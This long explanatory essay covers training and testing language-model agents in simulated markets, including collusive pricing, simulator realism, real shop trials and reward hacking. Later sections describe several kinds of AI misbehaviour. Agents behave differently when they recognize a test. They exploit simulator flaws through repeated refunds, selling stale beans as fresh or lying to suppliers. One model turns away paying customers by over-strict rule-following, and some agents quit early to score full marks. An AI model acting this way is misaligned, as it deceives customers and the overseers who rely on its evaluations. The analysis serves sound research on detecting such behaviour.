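In self-play, the agent learned a fixed markup from GRPO training. After 150 updates, it set all but 2 of 8,000 test prices at $1.50, close to the Nash price, and did not respond when a rival cut its price. When the researchers multiplied the currency by ten, the agent still added 50 cents to a product that now cost $10, although the Nash markup had become $4.73. The markup it had learned happened to suit the original market. Because its copies did not regularly cheat, self-play also gave it no incentive to respond to their prices.

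In the trading market, such a habit can look like successful collusion. Self-play taught the model to order exactly the value written in its prompt, so a value of 0.60 led to an order of 0.60. With plenty of random trading by others, this earned 1.15 times the Nash profit. A separate run with half as much random trading produced the same habit but earned only 0.30 times the Nash profit. The agent also ordered the same amount when it had no rival.

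A patient agent trained against the scripted rival that copies its last price learns to keep prices at the monopoly level. Tran and Yu then paired this agent with a copy of itself. Both charged exactly $2.00, twice the cost, and earned 1.50 times the Nash profit. But in all three training runs, when the audit forced one of them to cut its price by 10%, the other did not respond and the cut was profitable. Although the agent had learned not to undercut its rival, it hadn't learned to punish undercutting, because its training rival never cut prices first.

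The researchers therefore wrote a rival that charges the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cuts it by 10% to 25% about half the time. The agent learned to copy the cut one period later. This looks like retaliation, but it earns the agent more immediately. If the rival drops to $1.60 and then returns to the monopoly price of $1.93, an agent that charges $1.60 when the rival returns earns about $41 per 100 customers, compared with $34 if it charges $1.93.

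The table shows one training run for each rival, with the trained agent paired with a copy of itself. The last column is in units of one period's Nash profit.

| Trained against | Usual price | Profit, relative to Nash | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from making the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copies | $1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A rival that copies prices | $2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
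| A rival that cheats | $2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The last two agents have almost identical prices and profits, and their prices hardly ever change, so they can't be distinguished by statistics on ordinary play. But a competitor could undercut the first with no consequences, while the second would match the cut. When Tran and Yu put one of each in the same market, both again charged $2.00, and the audit correctly identified the one that punished price cuts.

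Not every agent that trained against the cheating rival became an enforcer. The researchers ran the training nine times with different random seeds. In seven runs, the paired copies held their price at about $2.00 and matched a 10% cut, but the cut lost money in only four of those seven. In the other two of the nine runs, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below. All nine agents had set similar prices and earned similar profits during training, so the difference was not visible in their training results. With only nine runs, the true share of enforcers could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

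Even when enforcement succeeds, it is weak. At $2.00, each firm earns $33.33 per 100 customers. A firm that cheats by cutting its price to $1.80 earns $8.80 more that period. If it then returns to $2.00 while its rival copies the $1.80, it earns $9.67 less than usual. The punishment is barely larger than the gain and comes later. In the three runs where cheating paid, the copies took turns charging the lower price. Over nine periods, the cheat gained five times and lost four times, which left it about $5 ahead. In the four runs where enforcement worked, the rival mostly kept its price down.

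Small price cuts from $2.00 can be profitable even when the rival matches them, because $2.00 is above the monopoly price and both firms would earn more by charging slightly less. In the first enforcing run, cuts of 2% and 5% were profitable, while a 20% cut lost more than one period's Nash profit.

### The price war the agents hardly ever tried

None of the nine agents learned that starting a price war was a better answer to the cheating rival than matching its cuts. Tran and Yu had programmed the rival to stop cheating for ten periods if the agent started a war, which meant charging at least 10 cents less than both the Nash price and the rival's reduced price. A war costs the agent about a quarter of one period's Nash profit, but over a 16-period session, an agent that held the monopoly price and answered every cut with a war would earn 5% more than one that matched the cuts.

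GRPO can reinforce only what the agent does in some of its rollouts, and the agents hardly ever started a price war. Each responded to about 40,000 price cuts during training, roughly 200 in each of the 200 updates, but started a war only 5 to 23 times. Even the agent that started the most wars did so only about once every nine updates. A war early in a session would have earned roughly one period's Nash profit more than matching the cut, which is a large advantage within a group, so the delay before a war pays off wasn't the obstacle.

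At the start of training, the model rarely matched the rival's price cuts either. But as training brought its prices down towards the rival's, copying the last price in its prompt became a way to match a cut. The price to charge in a price war appeared nowhere in the prompt. To test how much this mattered, the researchers added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained agents, and 16 of them opened with that price at least 97% of the time. However, they charged it unprovoked rather than in response to cheating.

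Changing the training method didn't solve the problem. PPO, which can still update the model when every rollout in a group agrees, also taught it to match. In a version with cheaper wars, rewarding the model for varying its answers led it to try more wars but not adopt them, and eventually the program couldn't read its answers. Table-based learners did find the war in 49 of 50 runs, because they begin by trying every price at random. However, they needed about 30 times as much experience as GRPO, and with a similar amount, only one run in 50 started any wars.

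Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the agent's answers to a price cut with a price war and updated the weights as if the agent had chosen it. In all four runs, the agent learned to start price wars, which made up 30% to 58% of its own answers by the end. In the first run, the rival cheated 2.4 times per session instead of 6.8. The agent learned nothing from the forced wars when the researchers left them out of the update. Forcing random prices instead also worked in two of three runs, though more slowly, so a developer needn't know the best answer in advance.

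The learned behavior often depended on the training conditions. In two of the four runs, paired copies started a price war after a 20% cut from the monopoly price, but only matched a 20% cut from $2.00, their usual price. In the third, they started a price war after a cut in period 3 but not in period 51. Training sessions had lasted only 16 periods, and the prompt shows the period number. In the fourth, the copies started a price war in every situation the researchers tested.

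In these experiments, the agents learned what their training rivals rewarded, but only among actions they readily tried. The largest model trained had 4 billion weights. Bigger ones might be more inventive, but size alone didn't help before training. Four larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion weights, started a war only twice in 31,543 opportunities. Shopkeeping may have the same limit. If an agent almost never tries a new supplier or a large price change, even an accurate simulator will give it little chance to learn that these are profitable.

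### Starting in an easy market

A developer can also change which situations the agent faces. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) use a curriculum that makes a market harder as the agent improves. They want agents that keep markets stable and honest, so they designed their two markets to go wrong.

In "The Crash", five firms sell the same product, which costs $1 to supply. Each customer compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest. The firms can undercut one another until they sell at a loss and go bankrupt. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash failed, and the survivors ended up charging 3.4 times the cost. 67% of GPT-5.4's firms failed, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's did.

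In "The Lemon Market", a dishonest seller uses several names to offer poor used cars as good ones. When buyers' low ratings ruin one name, the seller drops it and opens another, which starts with a rating of 0.8 out of 1.

Instructions helped somewhat. Karten and colleagues told some firms to be "stabilizing", which meant never selling below cost and not following competitors' price cuts. When all five firms had this instruction, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell to 7% if customers compared three firms, but every model's rate stayed above 65% if customers compared all five.

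The researchers then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a model with 9 billion weights, in the stabilizing role. They used REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, and had a frozen copy of the untrained model run the competitors. At first every firm is stabilizing, so holding a price above cost is less likely to lose customers to an undercutter. As more firms survive, the curriculum takes this help away:

| Firms surviving | Training markets |
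|---|---|
| Below 60% | All have five stabilizing firms |
| 60% to 75% | 60% have five, 40% have four |
| 75% to 85% | 40% have five, 30% have four, 30% have three |
| Above 85% | Some have only two or one |

After 27 rounds of 32 markets each, which took about a day on one processor, the agent's survival rate had risen from 21% to 87%. The ordinary competitors' survival rate also rose, from zero before training to 68% alongside the trained agent. Prices settled near $2.

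In the used-car market, the curriculum raised the number of dishonest sellers from three of the twelve to about seven. The trained buyer recognized 92% of them, up only slightly from 88% before training, though the market was getting harder.

To compare models, Karten and colleagues combine stability, resistance to fraud, market survival and profit into a score from 0 to 1. Training raised the 9B model's score from 0.47 to 0.79. Hermes 3, a model 45 times larger, came closest with 0.72, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38. Only the 9B model had practised in these markets, so its lead shows what specialized training can do, not that it is better at business generally. The researchers also scale each part of the score by the best model's result, so adding a new model can change every model's score.

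A high score doesn't mean that customers are getting a good deal. The score's "welfare" part measures how much of the market survives, so Tran and Yu's agents, which kept prices steady at twice the cost, could do well on it. Rewarding such prices may be acceptable when the alternative is a wave of bankruptcies.

Every firm in The Crash sells an identical product, and the competitors never learn. The dishonest seller also doesn't find new tricks when the buyer detects the old ones. Given Tran and Yu's findings, the buyer may have learned to resist this seller rather than fraud in general. Karten and colleagues say they have not tested opponents that adapt, and they suggest self-play as a next step. Self-play would give the agent rivals that change, but in Tran and Yu's pricing game it produced a fixed markup and no response to cheating.

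### A labour market without weight updates

Agents can also adapt to simulated competitors through what they read. *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a freelance platform called AI Work. In each round, an agent can bid for jobs or train one of its skills. Training a skill raises a hidden number in the simulator that makes the agent's work more likely to succeed, but doesn't change the language model's weights. Clients choose agents by price and public rating.

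In the main comparison, all the language-model agents used GPT-5 but had different prompts. Agents whose prompt told them to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead earned 633.5 on average, compared with 536.8 and 419.4 under two standard prompts. They trained less often but specialized more. When Chiu and colleagues tested the three instructions separately, self-assessment helped most and planning made almost no difference, perhaps because the model already planned without being told.

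The market's rules also changed the agents' behaviour. When everyone could see the winning bids, the agents undercut one another, pay fell, and they spent less time improving their skills. They trained more when pay depended on the quality of their work than when they received flat fees. The jobs are simple stand-ins for real work, so the amounts mean little outside the simulator. But a developer who used GRPO in such a market would have to choose between the same rules. With flat fees, the updates would reinforce winning jobs, and the quality of the work would affect the reward only through the agent's rating.

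## Realism: whether simulated success carries over to real markets

Any simulated profit, like the freelance agents' earnings, may mean little in a real market. Whether an agent's success carries over depends on which parts of the market the simulator reproduces accurately. A simulator can match a market closely in one way and still mislead the agent in another.

### Statistics, responses and rankings

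A simulator has *statistical realism* if its prices, sales and volatility resemble historical data. It has *response realism* if its customers and rivals react to the agent's actions as real ones would. It has *ranking realism* if the policies that earn more in the simulator also earn more in the real market. Statistical realism is the easiest to check because the developer needs only historical data. But training depends on ranking realism, since GRPO reinforces the rollouts that did better than the others.

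A simulator can match a market's past statistics and still be wrong about how people will respond to an agent's actions, or about which strategy is best. Suppose a sandwich shop makes 100 sandwiches a day at a cost of $2 each. It sells 80 at lunch for $6 and throws away the other 20. On a few days last year, the owner offered the leftovers at closing time for $3, without warning, and all 20 sold. An agent trained in a simulator that reproduces these records exactly learns to hold a closing sale every day. In the real shop, people would notice, and 30 of the 80 lunch customers might start waiting for the cheaper sandwich. Even if every leftover sold, the shop would then make $250 a day, compared with $280 without the sale.

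| Policy | Simulated profit per day | Real profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| No closing sales | $280 | $280 |
| A closing sale every day | $340 | $250 |

The simulator matches every figure in the shop's history but ranks the two policies incorrectly. A simulator with half as many customers would get all the sales figures wrong but still rank the policies correctly if the right share of its customers learned to wait.

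Economists call this problem the *Lucas critique*, after Robert Lucas, who described it in 1976. Governments were using models fitted to past patterns, such as the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Lucas pointed out that these patterns depended on what people expected under the old policy. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and the old relationship no longer holds. The lunch customers likewise paid $6 because they had no reason to expect a sale. Ten more years of records with a few surprise sales wouldn't show how many of them would wait for a sale if sales became regular.

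Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and expect, and to work out their behaviour from that. A simulator could do this by giving each customer a memory of recent prices and a willingness to wait. But the developer would still have to guess how willing customers are to wait, or find out by experiment, for instance by holding daily closing sales in some randomly chosen branches until customers get used to them. Checking ranking realism takes even more work, because the developer has to run several policies in both the simulator and the market and compare the two rankings.

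### How small errors add up

Small errors in a simulator's daily predictions can add up to a large error over a year. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the gap between a policy's value in a simulator and its value in reality. A policy's value is its expected total reward, discounted by a factor of γ for each step of delay.

The lemma uses two measures of error. The reward error, e_R, is the largest mistake in the reward for any one step. The transition error, e_P, is the largest mistake in the probability of any event on the next step, which mathematicians call the total-variation error. If the real chance of a late delivery is 6%, the simulator uses 5%, and everything else is right, then e_P is 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then

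value gap ≤ e_R ÷ (1 − γ) + γ × e_P × R_max ÷ (1 − γ)²

The first term adds up the same reward error on every step, e_R + γe_R + γ²e_R + …. The second term is larger because a wrong prediction about what happens next can change every later reward. Future rewards total at most R_max ÷ (1 − γ), so a transition error on one step adds at most γ × e_P × R_max ÷ (1 − γ) to the total error. This error can recur on every step, so the formula divides by (1 − γ) a second time.

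If a simulator's rewards are exactly right, e_P is 0.01, R_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.01², or 99. An agent that earned the maximum reward on every step forever would have a value of 100. So even though the simulator's probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point, the lemma guarantees almost nothing about the agent's long-run earnings.

| γ | Highest possible value | Lemma's limit on the gap | Largest gap that can occur |
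|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

The last column is smaller because the lemma counts some losses more than once. A gap of 49.7 can arise if, for example, a simulated shop earns 1 every day forever, while the real shop has a 1% chance each night of losing its licence for good. The simulated shop then has a value of 100 and the real one about 50.

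A worst-case bound doesn't predict how wrong a particular simulator will be. Most errors are less harmful than a lost licence, and some cancel out. The bound also applies to the value of a single policy, not to the ranking of several. If every policy has the same 1% chance of losing the licence, the simulator overstates the value of them all but may still rank them correctly. The ranking can go wrong when the agent's choices affect that chance, for example because one policy sells alcohol without checking ages.

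The bound shows that a developer can't infer good long-run results from small daily errors. Choosing between policies can also double the error. If each estimate may be off by 5, one policy can look 5 better than it is while the best looks 5 worse, so the agent may choose a policy that is up to 10 worse than the best. Developers also rarely know e_P, because it covers every situation the agent could get into, including prices that no shop has ever charged.

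### The same job in a simulator and an office

The company Andon Labs puts AI models in charge of real and simulated businesses, including vending machines of both kinds. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money from a machine in San Francisco. The model searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, and moves the goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to swap the goods, deliveries run late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

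The score is the final bank balance. Over five runs, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, Claude Opus 5 $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619. These balances exclude the cost of running the models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra cost $810 to run per simulated year, while GPT-6 Sol cost $104 and averaged a balance of $14,428. Andon Labs uses the simulator to test finished models, not to train them.

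The closest real counterpart is the shop in Anthropic's office, which Andon Labs helped run. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* compares it with the original Vending-Bench. In that simulator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a net worth of $2,218, while a person on the same task finished with $844. A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran the office shop and lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, and staff talked it into discounts and free goods.

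Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks the customers were the main reason for the difference. The simulated customers were other AI programs, whereas the office staff could chat with the shopkeeper and asked for things like tungsten cubes. If he is right, the simulator lacked response realism, because its customers didn't behave as people do when they find a shopkeeper they can persuade.

The office shop later improved. Anthropic replaced the model with newer ones, showed them what each item had cost, and made them check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare, although nobody had trained the models to run a shop. Newer models have also earned more in the simulator, so results in the two markets have at least moved in the same direction. But some of the office shop's improvement came from the better tools, and the staff had also begun to tire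 of asking for discounts.

The office also produced problems that a simulator's builder probably wouldn't think of. The shop was ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

### A café with few customers, and start-ups with almost none

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Two unusual deals probably account for over a quarter of that. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

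The early sales didn't last. Futurism, citing the Associated Press, reports that the café took in $5,700 in the period after opening and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. A simulator calibrated on those first two weeks would have far too many customers.

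The newest models have had no more success at starting businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), three models each invented and ran five real online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a web browser, and the means to take payments and advertise. The businesses ran for 77 hours from November 30, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

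| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The 15 businesses lost $2,742 in total, excluding the cost of running the models. The ranking mostly reflects how little each model spent. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending about $65 per business on advertising and selling nothing. It applied the rule that products must arrive within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 took in $698, mostly from funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent more than that on advertising.

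An earlier trial allows a comparison of the same model in simulated and real markets. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They had no genuine revenue, and their combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes over $9,000 in the Vending-Bench 2 simulation. It offered to fix companies' web pages and sent 20 messages, but got no replies. Bottleneck Labs had previously given the same model a day to grow an existing phone app, which went from 61 users to 66 with no new revenue (*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*).

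The start-ups had to find their own customers, which helps explain the contrast between their failures and the results in the simulator. In the vending-machine simulation, a formula produces sales every day if the stock and prices are reasonable. Skill at ordering stock and bargaining with suppliers is of little use to a business without customers. Bottleneck Labs counted 11 genuine visitors for all seven of its businesses. In MMM-Bench, every sale came from Google advertisements, and Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

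The gap between the simulated balance of $15,515 and the losses in the start-up trials doesn't measure one simulator's error, because the tests differed in other ways. The simulated year lasted more than a hundred times as long as the start-up trials, and many sound businesses lose money in their first three days. Apart from GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation and the trials mostly used different model versions. Neither start-up trial had human entrepreneurs working under the same conditions, so nobody knows how well people would have done. The trials do show that a high simulated balance is a poor guide to whether a model can start a business. But most importantly, none of the models had trained in the simulator first, so the trials don't show whether practice on simulated profit would have helped.

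### Trained in one place, tested in another

Measuring transfer requires training an agent in one environment and testing it in another, both before and after the training. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) did this in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, using a simulated computer-parts retailer. The agent works in customer support, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products and policies. Some records are incomplete, and a search may return only the first ten results without warning that there are more.

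The researchers used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks with 16 rollouts per task. A model grader checked the agent's final answer against a list of requirements written by experts, and the reward was the share of requirements the answer met. After one pass through the training tasks, the agent fully solved 36.8% of 150 unseen tasks, up from 25.4% before training.

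The agent also improved on tests from other developers. Its score on a simulated retail help desk rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. On the Tool Decathlon, whose 108 tasks range from marking coursework to managing servers, it rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. The agent solved 19 of those tasks in all three attempts, compared with 10 before training. Mehta and colleagues, who work for Surge AI, a company that builds such environments, attribute this transfer partly to the realism of their retailer. They didn't train a second agent in a less realistic version, so the cause could be the variety of the tasks or more practice with tools. The tests were also simulated, and the reward came from a grader, so the result is better evidence that office skills transfer than that commercial judgement does.

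Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, went further and replaced the original environment with a language model. Their system, DreamGym, predicts the result of each action by reasoning about it with the help of stored examples of real interactions. Agents trained entirely on these predictions did about as well as agents trained by GRPO or PPO in the original environments, which included WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent finds products that match a description. A copy of a simulator can therefore be good enough to train in. But WebShop's pages follow fixed rules, and its customers don't change how they respond to prices, so the experiment doesn't test the problem that Lucas described.

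The best evidence from a live market comes from advertising. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model at Meta to rewrite advertisers' text so that more people would click. They couldn't show every draft to the public, so they first built a stand-in for the readers:

1. They collected past advertisements that had run with several different texts but the same picture and target audience.
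2. They paired the texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as the winner.
3. They trained a *reward model* on these pairs to give any text a score.
4. They used PPO to train the writing model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, to produce high-scoring texts. A penalty for length stopped it from writing ever longer ones.

A ten-week trial in 2024 then tested the trained model, AdLlama, on real people. The trial randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to get suggestions either from AdLlama or from a model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative gain of 6.7%. Given the paper's standard error, the true gain could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 13%.

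Two features of this task made transfer easier. The reader sees an advertisement and either clicks or doesn't, so the rollout has only one step. Transition error, which dominates the simulation lemma's bound over long rollouts, therefore can't build up. The data also came close to a controlled experiment, because only the text differed between paired advertisements. This gave the reward model some response realism, which records of sales at changing prices often can't provide.

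The researchers trained their reward model on pairs of texts partly because training depends on comparing similar texts. When they tried training a reward model to predict the click rate itself, it was worse at predicting which of two similar texts would do better.

The experiment still doesn't show that AdLlama's advertisers made more money. Purchases are too rare to give a clear signal, so Jiang and colleagues used clicks instead. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Meta's software shows the most successful versions more often, so some of the gain may come from giving it more versions to choose from. Readers might also get used to the new style and stop responding, as the sandwich shop's customers got used to the sales.

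There is therefore good evidence that a simulator is realistic enough for a single short decision when many people have already responded to that decision in something like an experiment. Nobody has published comparable evidence for a language-model agent that trained on simulated profit and then ran a real shop for months.

### Varying, calibrating and finishing on live data

A developer who doesn't know how customers behave can train the agent on many possible behaviors. Roboticists call this *domain randomization* and have used it successfully. OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes a robot hand that learned in a simulator to turn a block to requested positions. The real hand managed a median of 13 turns in a row when the researchers had varied the simulated friction, weights and sensor errors, and a median of zero when they had varied nothing.

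The sandwich shop shows how this could help in a market. Suppose that nobody waits for a closing sale in half the simulated shops, and 30 customers do in the other half. Never holding a sale earns $280 a day, and always holding one averages $295. An agent that tries the sale for a while and stops if its lunch customers disappear can earn $340 in the first kind of shop and $280 in the second, minus the cost of the trial, for an average of nearly $310. Training on both kinds gives the agent a reason to learn to check its lunch trade, whereas it would gain nothing by checking in the original simulator.

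But the variation has to include the factors that affect results in real markets, and StoreBench's random openings all share one demand model. Robot designers know that friction exists and can vary it, but designers of simulated markets may not know which factors to vary. There doesn't seem to be a published test in which a language-model agent practised in simulated shops with varied customers and then did better in a real one.

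Calibration means adjusting the simulator until it matches real data. If the data only record ordinary trading, this mainly improves statistical realism, as the sandwich shop example shows. AdLlama's reward model is a better example to follow, because its data showed how people responded to different choices in similar conditions. Andon Labs calibrated more loosely, adding difficult suppliers and late deliveries to Vending-Bench 2 after running real vending machines. That probably makes the simulator a better test, but Andon Labs hasn't published a comparison showing that the new version predicts real profits better than the old one.

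The remaining remedy is to train mostly in the simulator and finish in the real environment. Chen and colleagues tested this in DreamGym. Agents first trained on invented responses improved further in the original environment, and needed far fewer interactions there than agents starting from scratch. An agent trained this way for a live market would make its early mistakes with simulated money and risk real money only during the final adjustments. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for advertising, in which AdLlama would be trained repeatedly on the click rates of its own texts, but they completed only one round, on old data.

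Small businesses would have trouble with this last stage because real customers arrive slowly. Meta needed tens of thousands of advertisers to detect a gain of 6.7%. If purchases vary only by ordinary chance, a café would need about 1,800 purchases under each policy to detect a gain of that size with a t-statistic of 2. At ten purchases a day, the comparison would take nearly a year, and Mona's café usually has fewer than ten a day. Live training is more practical for a company that can pool results from thousands of shops, or for mistakes large enough to show up within days.

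### When the agent recognizes the simulator

A simulator has to imitate not only customers but also the instructions, emails and sales reports the agent reads, since these may reveal that the market is artificial. In Vending-Bench 2, the model reads that its inbox refreshes automatically during the night and that its bank balance after one year is the only thing that counts, two things a real shop owner would be unlikely to write.

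Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Models and people both found tests easier to spot when the records showed an agent using tools, as records from a simulated shop would. Much stronger models have appeared since then.

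This matters for transfer because training changes what the agent does in situations like those it practised in. If simulated shops have a recognizable look, the agent can learn, without any intention to deceive, to refund customers promptly in shops with that look and behave as before elsewhere. Its scores on unseen tasks in the same simulator would still improve, because those tasks share that look. Tran and Yu's agent that started price wars early in a session but not late in one may have picked up a similar cue.

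Recognizing a simulation can also distort a test of a finished model. An agent may take risks with simulated suppliers that it wouldn't take with real ones, or behave better than usual because it suspects that someone is grading it. Petersson told PYMNTS that models "behave very differently in real life compared to in simulation". Recognition could explain that difference, but so could his own explanation, that human customers create stranger situations. The results from the office shop can't distinguish between the two.

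A developer could separate them by running the same simulated weeks twice, once with the obvious clues and once with ordinary-looking instructions, names and emails. Any consistent difference in the agent's conduct would come from the clues, since the customers are the same. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the agent might have recognized the simulator both times. Using records from real businesses would remove more clues, although the simulated customers' replies could still reveal the simulation.

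An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real shop as simulated. It might then ignore a complaint because it assumes the customer doesn't exist. Training in simulators could make this mistake more likely, since every shop the agent ran in training was simulated.

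## Exploiting the simulator instead of learning the skill

An agent can profit from a simulator's mistakes without recognizing that it is in a simulator. *Simulator exploitation* means earning reward through a flaw in the simulator that the real market does not share. It is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the job the score was supposed to measure. In its research on reward tampering, Anthropic describes the example of a program trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for items along the course. The program learned to circle and collect them repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

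### The repair test

A developer can test whether an agent is exploiting a flaw by repairing the flaw in a copy of the simulator and checking whether the same action still earns as much. A simulated coffee shop illustrates how this test distinguishes exploitation from overfitting, honest skill, and harmful conduct that would also be profitable in reality.

Suppose the agent keeps practising on the same 20 starting scenarios, and in most of them a rival closes on day twelve. If the agent learns to raise its prices on day twelve, it has overfitted. Rivals do sometimes close, so the simulator has no flaw to repair, but the habit will fail in a new scenario. An exploit, by contrast, keeps working in new scenarios because they run on the same faulty program. A good score on new scenarios from the same simulator is therefore evidence against overfitting but not against exploitation.

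The agent might instead discover that two small orders from a slow supplier cost less than one large one. This may surprise the designer, but the saving is real if the simulator has the right storage costs and delivery times. Or the agent might sell stale beans as fresh. If real customers would believe this too, no repair to the simulator will make the lie unprofitable. The problem is then the fifth premise, that what earns profit is what people want done.

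| Conduct | In fresh openings | After repair | In the real market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Stops paying | No flaw to repair | Stops paying |
| Unforeseen skill | Pays | Still pays | Pays |
| Harmful conduct that works | Pays | Still pays | Pays, at someone else's expense |
| Simulator exploitation | Pays | Stops paying | Doesn't pay |

### Hard cases

Suppose the shop returns a $50 case of beans to its supplier and an accounting bug books the refund twice. An agent that buys and returns cases all day makes $50 each time. It would make nothing if the bug were fixed, so it is exploiting the simulator. An agent that returns one damaged case gets the same extra $50, but returning that case would still be sensible after the fix. GRPO reinforces both behaviors because its update depends only on the money made. To tell them apart, the developer has to look at what the agent would do without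 the bug, as well as how much money it made.

Customers who never remember a bad purchase are harder to judge. Suppose a shop sells a bag of coffee for $20 and pays $10 for good beans or $4 for stale ones.

| Customers | Profit from good beans | Profit from stale beans |
|---|---|---|
| Buy monthly for a year and forget | $120 | $192 |
| Buy monthly for a year unless disappointed | $120 | $16 |
| Travellers who buy once | $10 | $16 |

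A developer can't get an answer from the repair test without first deciding which market the simulator represents. If it represents a neighbourhood shop, its customers' forgetfulness is a flaw, and selling stale beans exploits it. The same conduct would be profitable at a real airport kiosk, where customers never come back anyway.

A simulated supplier that believes any competitor's price the agent quotes can produce both problems at once. Suppose the agent falsely claims that a competitor sells a $10 bag of beans for $1, and the supplier matches it. A real supplier would refuse to sell at $1, but might believe a smaller lie and lower the price to $9. If so, $8 of the $9 saved per bag comes from the simulator's flaw, and $1 comes from deception that would work on real people. Fixing the simulated supplier removes the $8, but the agent can still gain $1 per bag by lying.

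An agent that earns the most by doing nothing may have learned the right policy. If every product sells below cost, the best policy is to stop buying, and a more accurate simulator would reward that too. An agent trained with a discount factor of zero also learns not to restock, but in that case the training settings are at fault.

A flaw in StoreBench's scoring caused a version of this problem. The score included credit for continuity, which the program divided by the number of periods the agent had played, so an agent that quit after 5 of 60 periods got full marks for continuity. Dividing by all 60 periods would have given it about 0.08. Raghuvanshi and colleagues found the flaw when they audited 756 trials from before they fixed the shop. The agent got full marks for continuity in 97% of the trials, and in 16 of those it had quit early.

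Their audit also found flaws that punished honest agents. Some payments included fractions of a cent, so a full refund rounded up to slightly more than the customer had paid, and the payment system rejected it but accepted smaller refunds. Customers who got all their money back in instalments never counted as repaid, which affected 4,965 returns. The rule for accepting refunds also made it most profitable to return 80 cents on the dollar. An agent trained in that shop could have learned to short-change customers without looking for a loophole.

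### Why optimisation finds the flaws

Suppose a developer has 1,000 policies that would each earn exactly 100 in the real market. The simulator misjudges each of them by a different amount, and its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The largest of 1,000 such errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so

best apparent profit = 100 + 3.24 × 10 ≈ 132

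The developer chooses this policy and gets 100. The more policies they compare, the larger the disappointment:

| Policies compared | Best apparent profit | True profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 | 100 |
| 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 149 | 100 |

This resembles a trading strategy that looks skilled only because it was the luckiest of 45 tried, except that more data from the simulator won't reveal the problem. The error is in the simulator, so the chosen policy will earn 132 there every time.

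Real policies also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead will usually be genuine. If true profits also vary with a standard deviation of 10, the winner appears to earn 146 but really earns about 123. Doubling the simulator's errors raises the winner's apparent profit to 172 but lowers its true profit to about 114.

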